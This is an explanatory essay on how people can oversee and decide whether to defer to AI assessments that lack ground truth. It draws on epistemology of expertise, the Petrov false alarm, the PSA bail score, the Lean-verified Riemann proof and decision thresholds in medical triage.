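# Overseeing AI judgments that cannot be checked

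## When an AI's judgment cannot be checked

People sometimes have to act on an AI system's judgment before they can compare it with a correct answer, and sometimes they never get one. A doctor may receive a program's estimate of the probability of bleeding from a brain scan, a judge a score for how likely a defendant is to return to court, and a planning ministry a forecast for 2050. Patients have always relied on physicians whose reasoning they could not test, and governments have relied on spies in the same way. But AI systems can produce such judgments in very large numbers, and on some questions they may know more than anyone who could review them.

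In April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as a report with no human involvement. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of a report, but said they will not do the analysts' thinking. Suppose that a later AI-generated report concludes that a foreign government intends to abandon a treaty, and an official has until Friday to respond. The official cannot sit in on the foreign cabinet to check this, and asking the system for its reasons yields more text from the same system. The official also cannot avoid the decision by waiting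 for the facts to come out, because doing nothing is also a response.

The conclusion about the treaty is an *assessment*, a judgment about what is or will be true that an AI system or a person gives to someone who must make a decision. An assessment need not be about the future. Likewise, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, calls the main output of any AI system a "prediction", even when that output diagnoses a past power failure. *Ground truth* is the correct answer that someone could score the assessment against, which here is what the foreign government intends. The *overseer* is the person or body that decides whether to act on the assessment.

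In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. Monitoring, on their account, means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, and intervening presupposes that the overseer can recognise when action is needed. Both are difficult when nobody knows the right answer. The official may have full authority to discard the treaty report but no way to tell whether it should be discarded. European law requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, yet Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power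 to prevent it.

Producing an assessment is also separate from deciding to act on it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, distinguishes the system's rating of a candidate from the employer's decision. It adds that handing doubtful cases to a human achieves little unless somebody has the job of finding more evidence and reassessing the candidate.

### Why the answer is missing

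Ground truth can be unavailable for different reasons, and the reason determines whether people will ever get any answers they could use to learn how good the assessor is.

Sometimes an AI's judgment can be checked only after a decision is due. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI tool that analyses head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The patient's next few days may well show whether the tool was right, but an emergency clinician has to decide quickly whether to treat.

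In other cases, an expert could check any one of the AI's judgments, but checking all of them would cost too much. Suppose software settles 10,000 insurance claims a day and an expert needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing every claim would take about 833 hours a day, the work of 104 people on eight-hour shifts. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem. Decisions arrive one after another, and for each one the overseer either accepts the AI system's output or calls in an expert auditor. The aim is to call the auditor as rarely as possible while keeping the share of errors that nobody audits below a limit the user sets.

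A decision can also hide the evidence that would have shown it to be wrong, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If a doctor accepts an AI system's judgment that a headache is harmless and sends the patient home, no scan will reveal the bleed that both of them missed. The same problem arises with bail. Many American courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to estimate whether a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a handbook from the initiative that promotes the score, the PSA's developers gathered records of 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half of them. In the rest, the data were incomplete or the defendants had been detained, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released.

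In intelligence work, someone is keeping the answer secret. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to a service that has access they lack. A policymaker cannot attend another country's deliberations, for example, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person. Secrecy also adds a problem that the late brain scan does not have, because an adversary who learns which evidence an AI system relies on has a motive to plant such evidence.

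An AI system's forecast about 2050 cannot be checked now because the events have not happened yet. Suppose the system estimates a 30 percent chance that a particular country will have nuclear weapons that year. By 2050, the developer will have retired the system, and the officials who relied on the forecast will probably have left office. Even then, a single outcome will be very weak evidence of whether the 30 percent estimate was right.

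Other assessments are beyond any human's ability to check. An AI system might conclude from thousands of its own experiments that a new method of training AI is safe, and support the conclusion with an argument that no researcher can follow. More time and money would not directly help, because nobody could recognise the correct answer even if they saw it.

Experts may also disagree about a question that has no single right answer. For example, two experienced interviewers might disagree about whether a candidate's reply showed leadership. Further discussion might lead them to agree, or it might show that they mean different things by "leadership". If an AI's rating matches one interviewer's, that shows only that the AI agrees with that interviewer, and it is unclear whether there is a correct rating to compare it with.

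These conditions often occur together, as in the treaty report, which involves both an adversary and a deadline. They also differ greatly in how soon the overseer can find out whether the AI was right. A hospital will know within months how often its scanning tool was wrong about the patients it followed up, while an agency that relies on forecasts for 2050 will wait decades for its first result.

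### Opacity and ordinary uncertainty

This problem is different from opacity, which is ignorance of how a system reaches its output. Most large AI models are opaque in this sense. But *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) endorses an argument by Durán and Jongsma that trust in AI depends on whether the outputs are reliable and does not necessarily require transparency. If that is right, an overseer can accept opacity as long as someone can find out how often the system is correct, which is hard to do when the correct answers are unknown.

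Ordinary uncertainty is different again, because we don't know the answer yet but have a way to find out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the boundary with a bibliography entry that gives a work's authors, title, journal and year. The work may not exist; the paper reports that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited something that did not. A checker who reads only the citing paper sees the same entry whether the cited work is real or invented, so the checker must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A second checker who reads the same pages is no better placed, but a search of the literature settles the matter.

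The doubtful citation is therefore a case of ordinary uncertainty, because the search is available. An assessment is uncheckable for an overseer when no comparable check exists, or when the check would take too long or cost too much. The argument shows only that a method that uses the citing paper alone cannot be right every time. A checker who knows which kinds of citation tend to be invented could still do much better than chance.

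A system can be opaque and still easy to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that no paper came with it. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read the code.

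Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on 21 November. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library, and several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. One of these accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities were still looking forward to an explanation of the proof's new ideas, so mathematicians could be sure of the result before they understood why it held. People only had to judge for themselves whether the short formal statement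 captured what Riemann had conjectured.

The bail score is the reverse case. It is a table of points, far simpler than a large AI model, and APPR publishes its factors and methods. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors, which include age at arrest, pending charges and earlier convictions. The score for missing a hearing uses only four of them. Staff enter the facts of the case, and software adds up the points and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A defendant could do the sum by hand. But if the score is 6 and the judge orders detention, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come to court if released. Repeating the sum checks only the arithmetic, and even complete knowledge of the formula does not show what the defendant would have done.

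### When an expert's answer stands in for the truth

An overseer who has an answer key may still not have the truth. ISO/IEC define ground truth as the value attached to an item of labelled data, and warn that this value need not match the real world. Medical usage is similarly loose. Moore and Toumpanakis explain in *Ground truth*, an entry in the radiology reference Radiopaedia, that the labels on medical images sometimes come from pathology or laboratory results and sometimes from the opinion of experienced radiologists. A better name for such a key is a *reference standard*, meaning the answer that people have agreed to score against. The bail score's developers wanted to predict crime and used arrests as their reference standard, although police miss some offences and arrest some innocent people.

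Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They gave AI agents, systems that write and run code on their own, the stages of an analysis from fly neuroscience. In the experiments being analysed, researchers use light to switch particular neurons on and off, film the flies, and measure how their movement changes. For some of the stages, the team had labelled data and scored both the agent and a scientist's existing solution against the labels. The agent passed if its score was at least (1 − ε) times the scientist's, where ε is a small tolerance. Under this rule an agent can score higher than the scientist, and in two of the stages some agents did.

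Other stages had no labels, or none that the team could practically obtain. For these Horstmann and colleagues treated the scientist's solution as the reference, and an agent passed only if every one of its outputs lay within ε of the scientist's:

max |agent − scientist| ≤ ε

An agent can no longer beat the scientist, because any large difference between their results counts as the agent's error. Suppose the true value of a measurement is 10, the scientist's code gives 14, and the tolerance ε is 2. An agent that reports 10 fails, and one that reports 13 passes. A pass guarantees only that the agent's error is no more than ε plus the scientist's error. Here that limit is 6, but in practice nobody would know the scientist's error.

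Some of the errors were the scientist's. Agents kept failing one stage on particular experiments, and when the team looked closely, they found flipped coordinates in the reference. In another stage, the reference code computed some angles wrongly, and the scientist's definitions of certain features contained errors that had survived several rounds of peer review. Other failures in that stage occurred because the tolerance was too strict. A mismatch with a reference standard is therefore ambiguous until someone investigates it, which experts could do here by going back to the data. Where no one can do that, a mistaken reference stays in place and the more accurate system gets the lower score.

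Horstmann and colleagues mention one improvement they did not try, which is to measure how far two scientists differ on the same task and use that difference as the tolerance. This would replace a negotiated number with a measured one, but it would not expose a mistake both scientists made.

The agents also could not make up for a missing standard by judging their own work. In the stage that required tracking the flies' bodies, they had no labels and no measure of success, and in six of eight trials the agent handed in a version worse than one it had already produced. In the stage that required locating points on the flies' bodies, the team supplied a measure, and agents handed in their best version in nine of eleven trials. Newer models have since replaced the ones these agents ran on.

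The official with the treaty report has no labels and no scientist's solution, and the deadline is still Friday. What would justify deferring to the system, that is, adopting its assessment because of its source without checking the reasons? What evidence can the official obtain in place of the answer? And how should the official act on that evidence, when either trusting the report or ignoring it could be a mistake?

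## What it means to defer, and what justifies it

An official who reads the treaty report and defers to the AI system believes that the foreign government will withdraw because the system concluded that it will. If the system had concluded that the government would keep to the treaty, the official would have believed that instead. An official who had already concluded from the newspapers that the government would withdraw merely agrees with the system.

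Relying on an assessment means acting on it, which does not require believing it. The official may think the report is probably wrong and still prepare for a withdrawal, because preparing takes little effort. Trust is an attitude to the source as a whole. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, cites Annette Baier's description of trust as "accepted vulnerability", meaning that someone who trusts a source lowers their guard against its mistakes. People usually defer to sources they trust, but an official who will have nothing better by Friday might defer to a source they trust very little. Deference also comes in degrees. An official who raises their estimate of the chance of withdrawal from 40 to 70 percent after seeing the system's estimate of 90 percent has partly deferred.

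### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Philosophers express complete deference as a formula. For a claim q and an expert,

Pr(q | the expert's probability for q is x) = x

where Pr stands for the probabilities of the person who defers. If the expert's figure is 90 percent, that person's figure becomes 90 percent, whatever it was before. The formula describes what deferring is and gives no reason to do it. It also gives the wrong answer in several situations.

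The system's numbers may be misleading. If the claims it rates at 90 percent come true only 70 percent of the time, an official who knows this should use 70 percent instead. The official may also have information the system lacks. If the foreign minister resigned an hour ago and the system has no access to the news, copying its estimate would ignore the resignation. The official should instead try to work out what the estimate would be if the system had the news, or enter the news and ask again.

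The formula also fails, more subtly, when experts are unsure of themselves. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if the expert is less than certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose that either A or B is true. If A is true, the expert is 70 percent confident in A; if B is true, the expert is only 40 percent confident in A. Someone who knows this and learns that the expert is 70 percent confident should be certain of A, but under the formula they would be only 70 percent confident.

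An obvious repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning their own opinion. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose an expert always gives 20 percent to whichever of A and B is true. Once told their own opinion, the expert could infer which is true, so the rule allows deference to them even though their actual opinions always favor the false option.

Their own proposal is that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's opinions rather than one's own, as if granting a power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They add that deference can be local, since people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Local deference suits the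 official, who needs to know only whether the system's probabilities about this treaty would guide the decision better than the official's own. But the answer depends on how accurate the official expects the system to be, and that expectation is hard to form without ground truth.

### Replacing one's own view

*Preemptionism* is the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question and not merely join them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. The main argument for it, which philosophers call the track-record argument, runs roughly as follows:

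1. On questions of a certain kind, the source is right more often than the overseer.
2. An overseer who always adopts the source's answer will be right as often as the source.
3. An overseer who gives weight to their own view will sometimes overrule the source, and has no way to tell which of the source's answers are wrong.
4. When they overrule it, they will therefore be wrong more often than the source would have been.
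5. So the overseer does best to set their own view aside.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients. The doctor is right about 60 and the AI about 90, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 42 patients, and the AI will be right about 36 of those. A doctor who always adopts the AI's answer gets 90 right. If she insists on her own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen without any insight into who is right, she gets only 80. Overruling the AI improves her results only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it, and she is right in one out of seven disagreements overall.

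The arithmetic is sound, but the first premise needs support. Jäger quotes two tests from Zagzebski for taking someone as an authority. The first requires a conscientious judgment that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter out alone, and the second requires a conscientious judgment that the resulting belief is more likely to survive one's own later reflection. An overseer could apply the second test without seeing a correct answer, and as Zagzebski wrote in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), surviving such reflection is the only test anyone has of whether a belief fits its object.

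Zagzebski's critics reply with the example of a father who cannot believe that his son died in a war, despite substantial evidence. He could restore harmony among his beliefs by dropping every one that conflicts with his son being alive. Zagzebski accepts that people can resolve such conflicts in more than one way, but says they must look for the most conscientious way, which is sometimes clear and sometimes not. This gives the official little support, because a wrong report about the treaty could fit everything the official believes, particularly if an adversary designed it to.

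### Adding the source's view to one's own

Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend versions of the *total evidence view*, which holds that a person should treat an authority's assessment as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. The difficulty is that the authority may already have used some of that same knowledge to reach the assessment.

Suppose a diagnosis starts at even odds. The doctor's evidence alone makes it 60 percent likely, or 1.5 to 1. The AI's assessment alone makes it 90 percent likely, or 9 to 1. If the two are independent, the odds multiply to 13.5 to 1, or about 93 percent. But if the AI read the doctor's notes and made full use of them, its 9 to 1 already includes the doctor's evidence. Multiplying by 1.5 would count that evidence twice, so the correct probability is still 90 percent.

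In general, the doctor should multiply the AI's odds by this ratio:

Pr(doctor's evidence | diagnosis right, AI's assessment) / Pr(doctor's evidence | diagnosis wrong, AI's assessment)

The ratio is 1.5 if the evidence is independent and 1 if the AI has already taken it fully into account. With partial overlap it might be 1.2, which gives just under 92 percent. The doctor therefore needs to know what evidence the AI has used, and she can often find that out without knowing whether the diagnosis is right.

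This calculation also shows that people can give weight to their own view without ever overruling the source, contrary to the third premise of the track-record argument. If the errors are independent, the doctor's agreement raises the probability that the AI is right from 90 percent to 93, and her disagreement lowers it to 86. Either way, the AI's answer is still the more likely one, so a doctor who weighs the evidence correctly will never overrule the AI in this example, and will still be right about 90 patients. She also learns which patients' diagnoses are less secure. But if she has one strong piece of evidence that the AI lacks, enough on its own to make the diagnosis 95 percent likely to be wrong, the probability that the AI is right falls to about 32 percent and she should overrule it.

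Dormandy argues that an authority's belief together with a further supporting reason makes a claim more probable than the authority's belief alone. As Jäger presents the argument, the two reasons must be consistent and logically independent, and neither may lower the other's probability. Those conditions are not enough, because the doctor's notes and the AI's assessment can meet all of them even when the AI has already made full use of the notes, in which case the notes add nothing. Jäger doubts the charge of double counting. He argues that if someone holds a belief for a certain reason and discovers that an authority holds it partly for the same reason, the discovery is a new reason and can add support. A doctor at 60 percent does gain support when she learns of the AI's assessment, but it raises her confidence only to 90 percent.

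Another objection to preemptionism concerns outrageous advice. If a doctor who has always given sound advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. But to recognize that the advice is outrageous, the patient must use the knowledge that preemption sets aside. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemptionism, replies that laypeople can still use reasons from outside the field, such as a logical mistake, a disagreement among authorities, or a conflict with another discipline.

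An authority may also have overlooked something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, ordered 5,500 feet and a different route, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński went along with it. Jäger takes the story to suggest that the instructor hadn't considered the trainee's good reasons for his plan. But the instructor knew the route by heart, and a trainee would be rash to act on his own calculation when he can't tell whether it has missed a local hazard.

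Lackey objects that people raised in an irrational community will sincerely judge its leaders reliable, so preemption would keep them deferring to those leaders. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities if authority requires actual superiority. He admits that this does not help people who have chosen the wrong leader. The official is in a similar position, because defining an authority as superior does not show whether the system is superior. The total evidence view, by contrast, lets people keep weighing their own reasons, but it leaves them to decide how much those reasons are worth, which amateurs can easily overestimate.

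### Four grounds for withholding deference

Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies the total evidence view to AI systems. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI, because users may assume that a highly accurate system has already considered their reasons, and the system shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them otherwise. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained output also loses her reasons without getting any from the system.

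His rule is that a user should defer by default to an AI system with a demonstrated advantage in the field, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- *Domain mismatch:* the claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- *Signs of unreliability:* evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority:* a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
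- *Novel evidence:* the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange describes AI outputs as reasons that contribute to a judgment, but the rule is closer to all-or-nothing. If none of the four grounds applies, the user defers. That fits the double-counting example quite well, because the doctor's evidence matters only if the AI has not used it.

An overseer who never sees outcomes may find it hard to tell whether a ground applies. Novel evidence is the easiest to detect. The official knows about the minister's resignation and can find out whether the system had that news, although judging which way it should shift the answer may take expertise the official lacks. Disagreement is visible too, but the rule requires a comparably reliable dissenter, and comparing reliability normally requires outcomes. Some signs of unreliability, such as contradictory answers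 to the same question, can be detected without knowing the correct answers. A consistent bias would not show up this way, because every answer would be wrong in the same direction.

Domain mismatch is the most awkward of the four grounds. Validating a system ordinarily means comparing its answers with known ones. If nobody has learned what a foreign cabinet intended, the system can't have been validated for treaty forecasting, and this ground always applies. Developers might validate the system on similar questions with known answers, but then someone has to judge how similar the questions are.

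So an overseer who finds no reason to withhold deference has learned little if they could not have seen such a reason. Lange accepts that few current AI systems qualify for deference under his account. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice trouble. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation. The treaty system does not qualify, so the official cannot defer to it by default.

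### Choosing between experts without an answer key

Suppose the ministry's own specialist thinks the foreign government will stay in the treaty. The official must choose between two sources without knowing enough to judge the question directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can make such a choice reasonably. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, others' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

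Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of these. A novice who can't answer a question when the expert does can sometimes check the expert's answer later. For example, only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether a repair worked.

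When no outcome ever arrives, this evidence is unavailable, and credentials lose much of their value. A credential shows that other experts approve of someone. Goldman argues that novices can trust such approval more widely once they have verified a few experts directly, because those experts train and vouch for others. If nobody has been able to verify anyone in a field, its credentials may show only that its members think alike. The specialist's credentials still have some value if they rest on success with related questions that were eventually answered.

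Agreement among experts still counts as evidence, but only under a strict condition. Goldman proves that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true. The agreement of a guru's thousand devoted followers therefore adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same is true of a follower who echoes the guru 80 percent of the time, whether or not the guru is right. Treating such a second opinion as new evidence is double counting, as in the example of the doctor's notes. A novice can learn something about independence without seeing outcomes, for example by asking whether two scientists ran separate experiments. But independent sources help only if each is better than chance, and independence alone does not show that.

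Arguments are even weaker evidence. The official usually can't judge an expert's premises, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only coaching or skill in debate. That warning applies strongly to language models, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, whether or not the answer is good.

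Only evidence about interests and biases remains mostly usable, because it never depended on knowing who was right. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The official can likewise ask who built the treaty system, who paid for it, and whether the specialist's career depends on the treaty. The answers may justify discounting one source, but they cannot show that the other is competent, because a source with no motive to mislead may still know nothing, and a bias shared by everyone in a field is hard for an outsider to notice.

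### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker outside Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had indicated that the United States had launched five ballistic missiles, and that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov correctly treated it as a false alarm. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Man who Saved the World* explains that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

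Petrov later said his main reason was the small number of missiles. An American first strike would have been a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also doubted the satellite technology, which was fairly new. In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis describes the decision as a gut feeling.

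Preemptionism does not clearly settle what Petrov should have done. The satellites could observe the launch sites and he could not, so he might have judged them the better source on whether missiles had left their silos and believed the warning. But nobody had ever seen how the system performed in a nuclear attack, and the word "highest" on the screen was the system's own rating of its reliability. There was therefore little evidence that it was more reliable than he was.

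On the total evidence view Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy. Some invented numbers show how much that mattered. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, that 1 real attack in 100 would have appeared as five missiles, and that the system produced a false alarm of this kind on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that the warning was real are then

(1/10,000 × 1/100) : 1/1,000 = 1 : 1,000

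If a real attack were certain to begin with five missiles, the odds of an attack would be 1 to 10. If such false alarms also occurred on only 1 night in 10,000, the odds would be even. So Petrov's judgment was reasonable if he had good grounds to expect a barrage or to think that false alarms were much more common than attacks. His training gave him grounds to expect a barrage, and the newness of the system made the second belief plausible. He did not need to have seen how any earlier alert turned out.

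Lange's four grounds do not all fit Petrov's case equally well. Petrov had novel evidence if the computer's warning was based only on the number of launches and not on what a real attack would look like. The newness of the system was a reason for caution but not a sign of recurring errors. Ground radar was more reliable and showed nothing unusual, but it could not have detected the missiles until minutes later, so the lack of a detection could not help him at first. The actual fault was arguably a domain mismatch, since the satellite was observing clouds in lighting that it could not interpret. Petrov had no way of knowing that, so his reason for doubting the warning, though good, was unrelated to the fault.

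Luck therefore played a large part. If the sunlight had produced two hundred apparent launches instead of five, the number of launches would have given Petrov a reason to believe the alarm instead of his main reason to doubt it. If the United States had started a war with five missiles that night, an officer with the same evidence could have reasoned just as well and been wrong. People remember Petrov because the alarm was false, so his success does not show how often officers who overrule warning systems are right.

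Petrov still had to decide what to do about an alert he doubted. He could have reported it anyway, as his orders required, and left the decision to his superiors. But according to the BBC, Soviet retaliation would then have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. If his superiors were likely to wait for the radar, even a small chance that the alert was real might have justified reporting it. But if they were likely to launch at once, reporting an alert that was probably false could have started a war.

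## Error costs and deadlines in medical triage

One of Petrov's two possible mistakes was far worse than the other, so what he should do depended only partly on the probability that the alert was real. Nurses in emergency departments face a milder form of this problem many times a shift. They practise *triage*, sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and must do it within minutes, before any test results are back. A nurse who thinks a patient's chest pain is probably indigestion may still be right to send the patient straight to a doctor.

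### How likely is likely enough

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving them untreated, and let C be the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so the doctor should treat when pB is the larger of the two. Rearranging gives

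p > C / (B + C)

Suppose antibiotics help a patient with meningitis nine times as much as they harm a patient without it. The threshold probability for treatment is then 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent. If an AI system puts the probability of meningitis at 15 percent, the doctor should give the antibiotics, even though the patient probably does not have it. The threshold is 50 percent only when the benefit and harm are equal, and the doctor can then decide by asking whether the diagnosis is more likely true than false.

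The same rule can make the official's problem with the treaty report much easier. Suppose the amount saved by preparing for a withdrawal that happens is nineteen times the amount wasted by preparing for one that doesn't. The official should then prepare once the chance of withdrawal passes 5 percent. If a system estimates that chance at 30 percent and a specialist estimates it at 90 percent, both estimates lead to the same decision, and the official does not need to find out which is closer to the truth.

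Near the threshold, an inaccurate probability can lead the official to the wrong decision. If claims that the system rates at 8 percent come true only 2 percent of the time, an official who relies on the 8 percent figure will prepare when it isn't worth it. The rule also needs B and C in the same units. In a crowded emergency department, somebody has to decide how many hours of other people's waiting are as bad as one delayed diagnosis, and they can't work that out from information about the patient's illness, however much they have.

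### Testing first, and what the delay costs

Doctors can often run a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added this option and derived two thresholds in place of one. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without a test, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without one, and in between she should test and follow the result. If the test detects a share s of the sick, wrongly flags a share f of the healthy, and does harm T in itself, the thresholds are

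testing threshold = (fC + T) / (fC + sB)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f)C − T) / ((1 − f)C + (1 − s)B)

If B = 9 and C = 1 as before, and a test detects 90 percent of the sick, wrongly flags 10 percent of the healthy and has a small harm of 0.05, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between about 2 and 47 percent. At 60 percent the test is pointless, because even a negative result would leave the probability at 14 percent, above the 10 percent needed for treatment. Similarly, an AI system's second opinion is worth having only if some answer it might give would change what the doctor does.

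Results also take time, and a sick patient may get worse while waiting for them. Suppose the wait reduces the benefit of treating a sick patient after the test from 9 units to 9 − D. At a probability of 10 percent, treating at once and not treating are equally good, and testing is worth 0.67 units more than either. The delay reduces that advantage by 0.09D on average, so the doctor should wait for the result unless D is more than about 7.4. At 40 percent, testing is worth only 0.13 units more than treating at once, and a delay that took away 4 percent of the benefit of treatment would cancel that advantage.

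Waiting for a test result is most useful when the doctor is least sure what to do, and that is also when a deadline does the most harm if it stops her from getting the result. For a patient who already looks quite ill, a moderately good test that takes an hour may be worse than no test.

### Two judges and one queue

Suppose a hospital must choose between a human and an AI system to pick out critical patients, and one patient in ten is critical. The human catches 80 percent of the critical patients and correctly clears 90 percent of the rest. The AI catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent. Among 1,000 patients, the AI misses 10 fewer critical ones than the human but raises 90 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than nine false alarms.

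Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure for the hospital to use. The human is right about 890 patients and the AI about 810, but someone who cleared every patient without looking would be right about 900.

The hospital could also use both judges and flag a patient when at least one does, or only when both do. The table assumes that their errors are unrelated and gives total costs as multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

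| Who flags the patient | Critical patients missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 5 false alarms | Cost if a miss equals 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 90 | 190 | 490 |
| AI alone | 10 | 180 | 230 | 380 |
| Either one | 2 | 252 | 262 | 292 |
| Both together | 28 | 18 | 158 | 578 |

Following one judge alone never minimizes the expected harm from errors here. When the two judges disagree, their opinions happen to cancel out exactly, so the patient's chance of being critical is still 10 percent. If a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is below 10 percent and the hospital should act on every disagreement. If it is less than nine times as bad, the hospital should act on none of them. The hospital can therefore decide by judging how bad each error is, without learning who was right about any particular patient. But it needs the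 four accuracy figures, which had to come from cases with known answers.

In practice, a nurse's errors and a program's are rarely unrelated, because both look at the same pulse and blood pressure. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a comparison by Nover and colleagues (2025), in which nurses and a machine-learning model predicted at triage which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses caught 64.8 percent of eventual admissions and the model 70.8 percent, and the model was also more accurate overall. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone, so the nurses apparently added little information that the model lacked. However, hospital admission is a broader outcome than critical illness, and nurses may know more about the cases that matter most.

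The example is also artificial because it treats the AI's cut-off as fixed. A human judge's cut-off is hard to change, but many AI systems produce a probability, and a hospital can choose the level that triggers an alarm. An AI that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent at one setting might catch 80 percent and clear 93 percent at another, and would then beat the human however the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. Comparing the two at a single setting confuses how well each tells patients apart with how readily each raises an alarm.

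### How emergency departments set the balance

Hospitals use standard urgency scales, such as the Manchester Triage System and the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. More than 70 percent of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). Using the ESI, a nurse works through a series of questions, drawing on vital signs and judgment, and gives the patient a level from I, the most critically ill, to V, the least. The level also depends on how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the nurse expects the patient to need.

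The nurse can *undertriage* a patient, rating them as less urgent than they are, or *overtriage* them, rating them as more urgent. Trauma services tolerate far more overtriage than undertriage. The American College of Surgeons has aimed to keep undertriage of injured people at 5 percent or less while accepting overtriage of 25 to 35 percent. An ambulance crew that almost never took lightly injured people to a trauma centre would probably take some badly injured people to hospitals that could not operate on them.

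Overtriage also does harm, mostly to other patients. On a quiet night, a needless level II may take only a few minutes of a doctor's time. When the waiting room is full, the same decision delays someone who may be sicker, and Sax and colleagues cite evidence that long waits are associated with a higher risk of death. If crowding tripled the harm from a false alarm in the meningitis example, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. A nurse who rated everybody level II would miss few emergencies on paper, but the ratings would no longer prioritize any patient over another.

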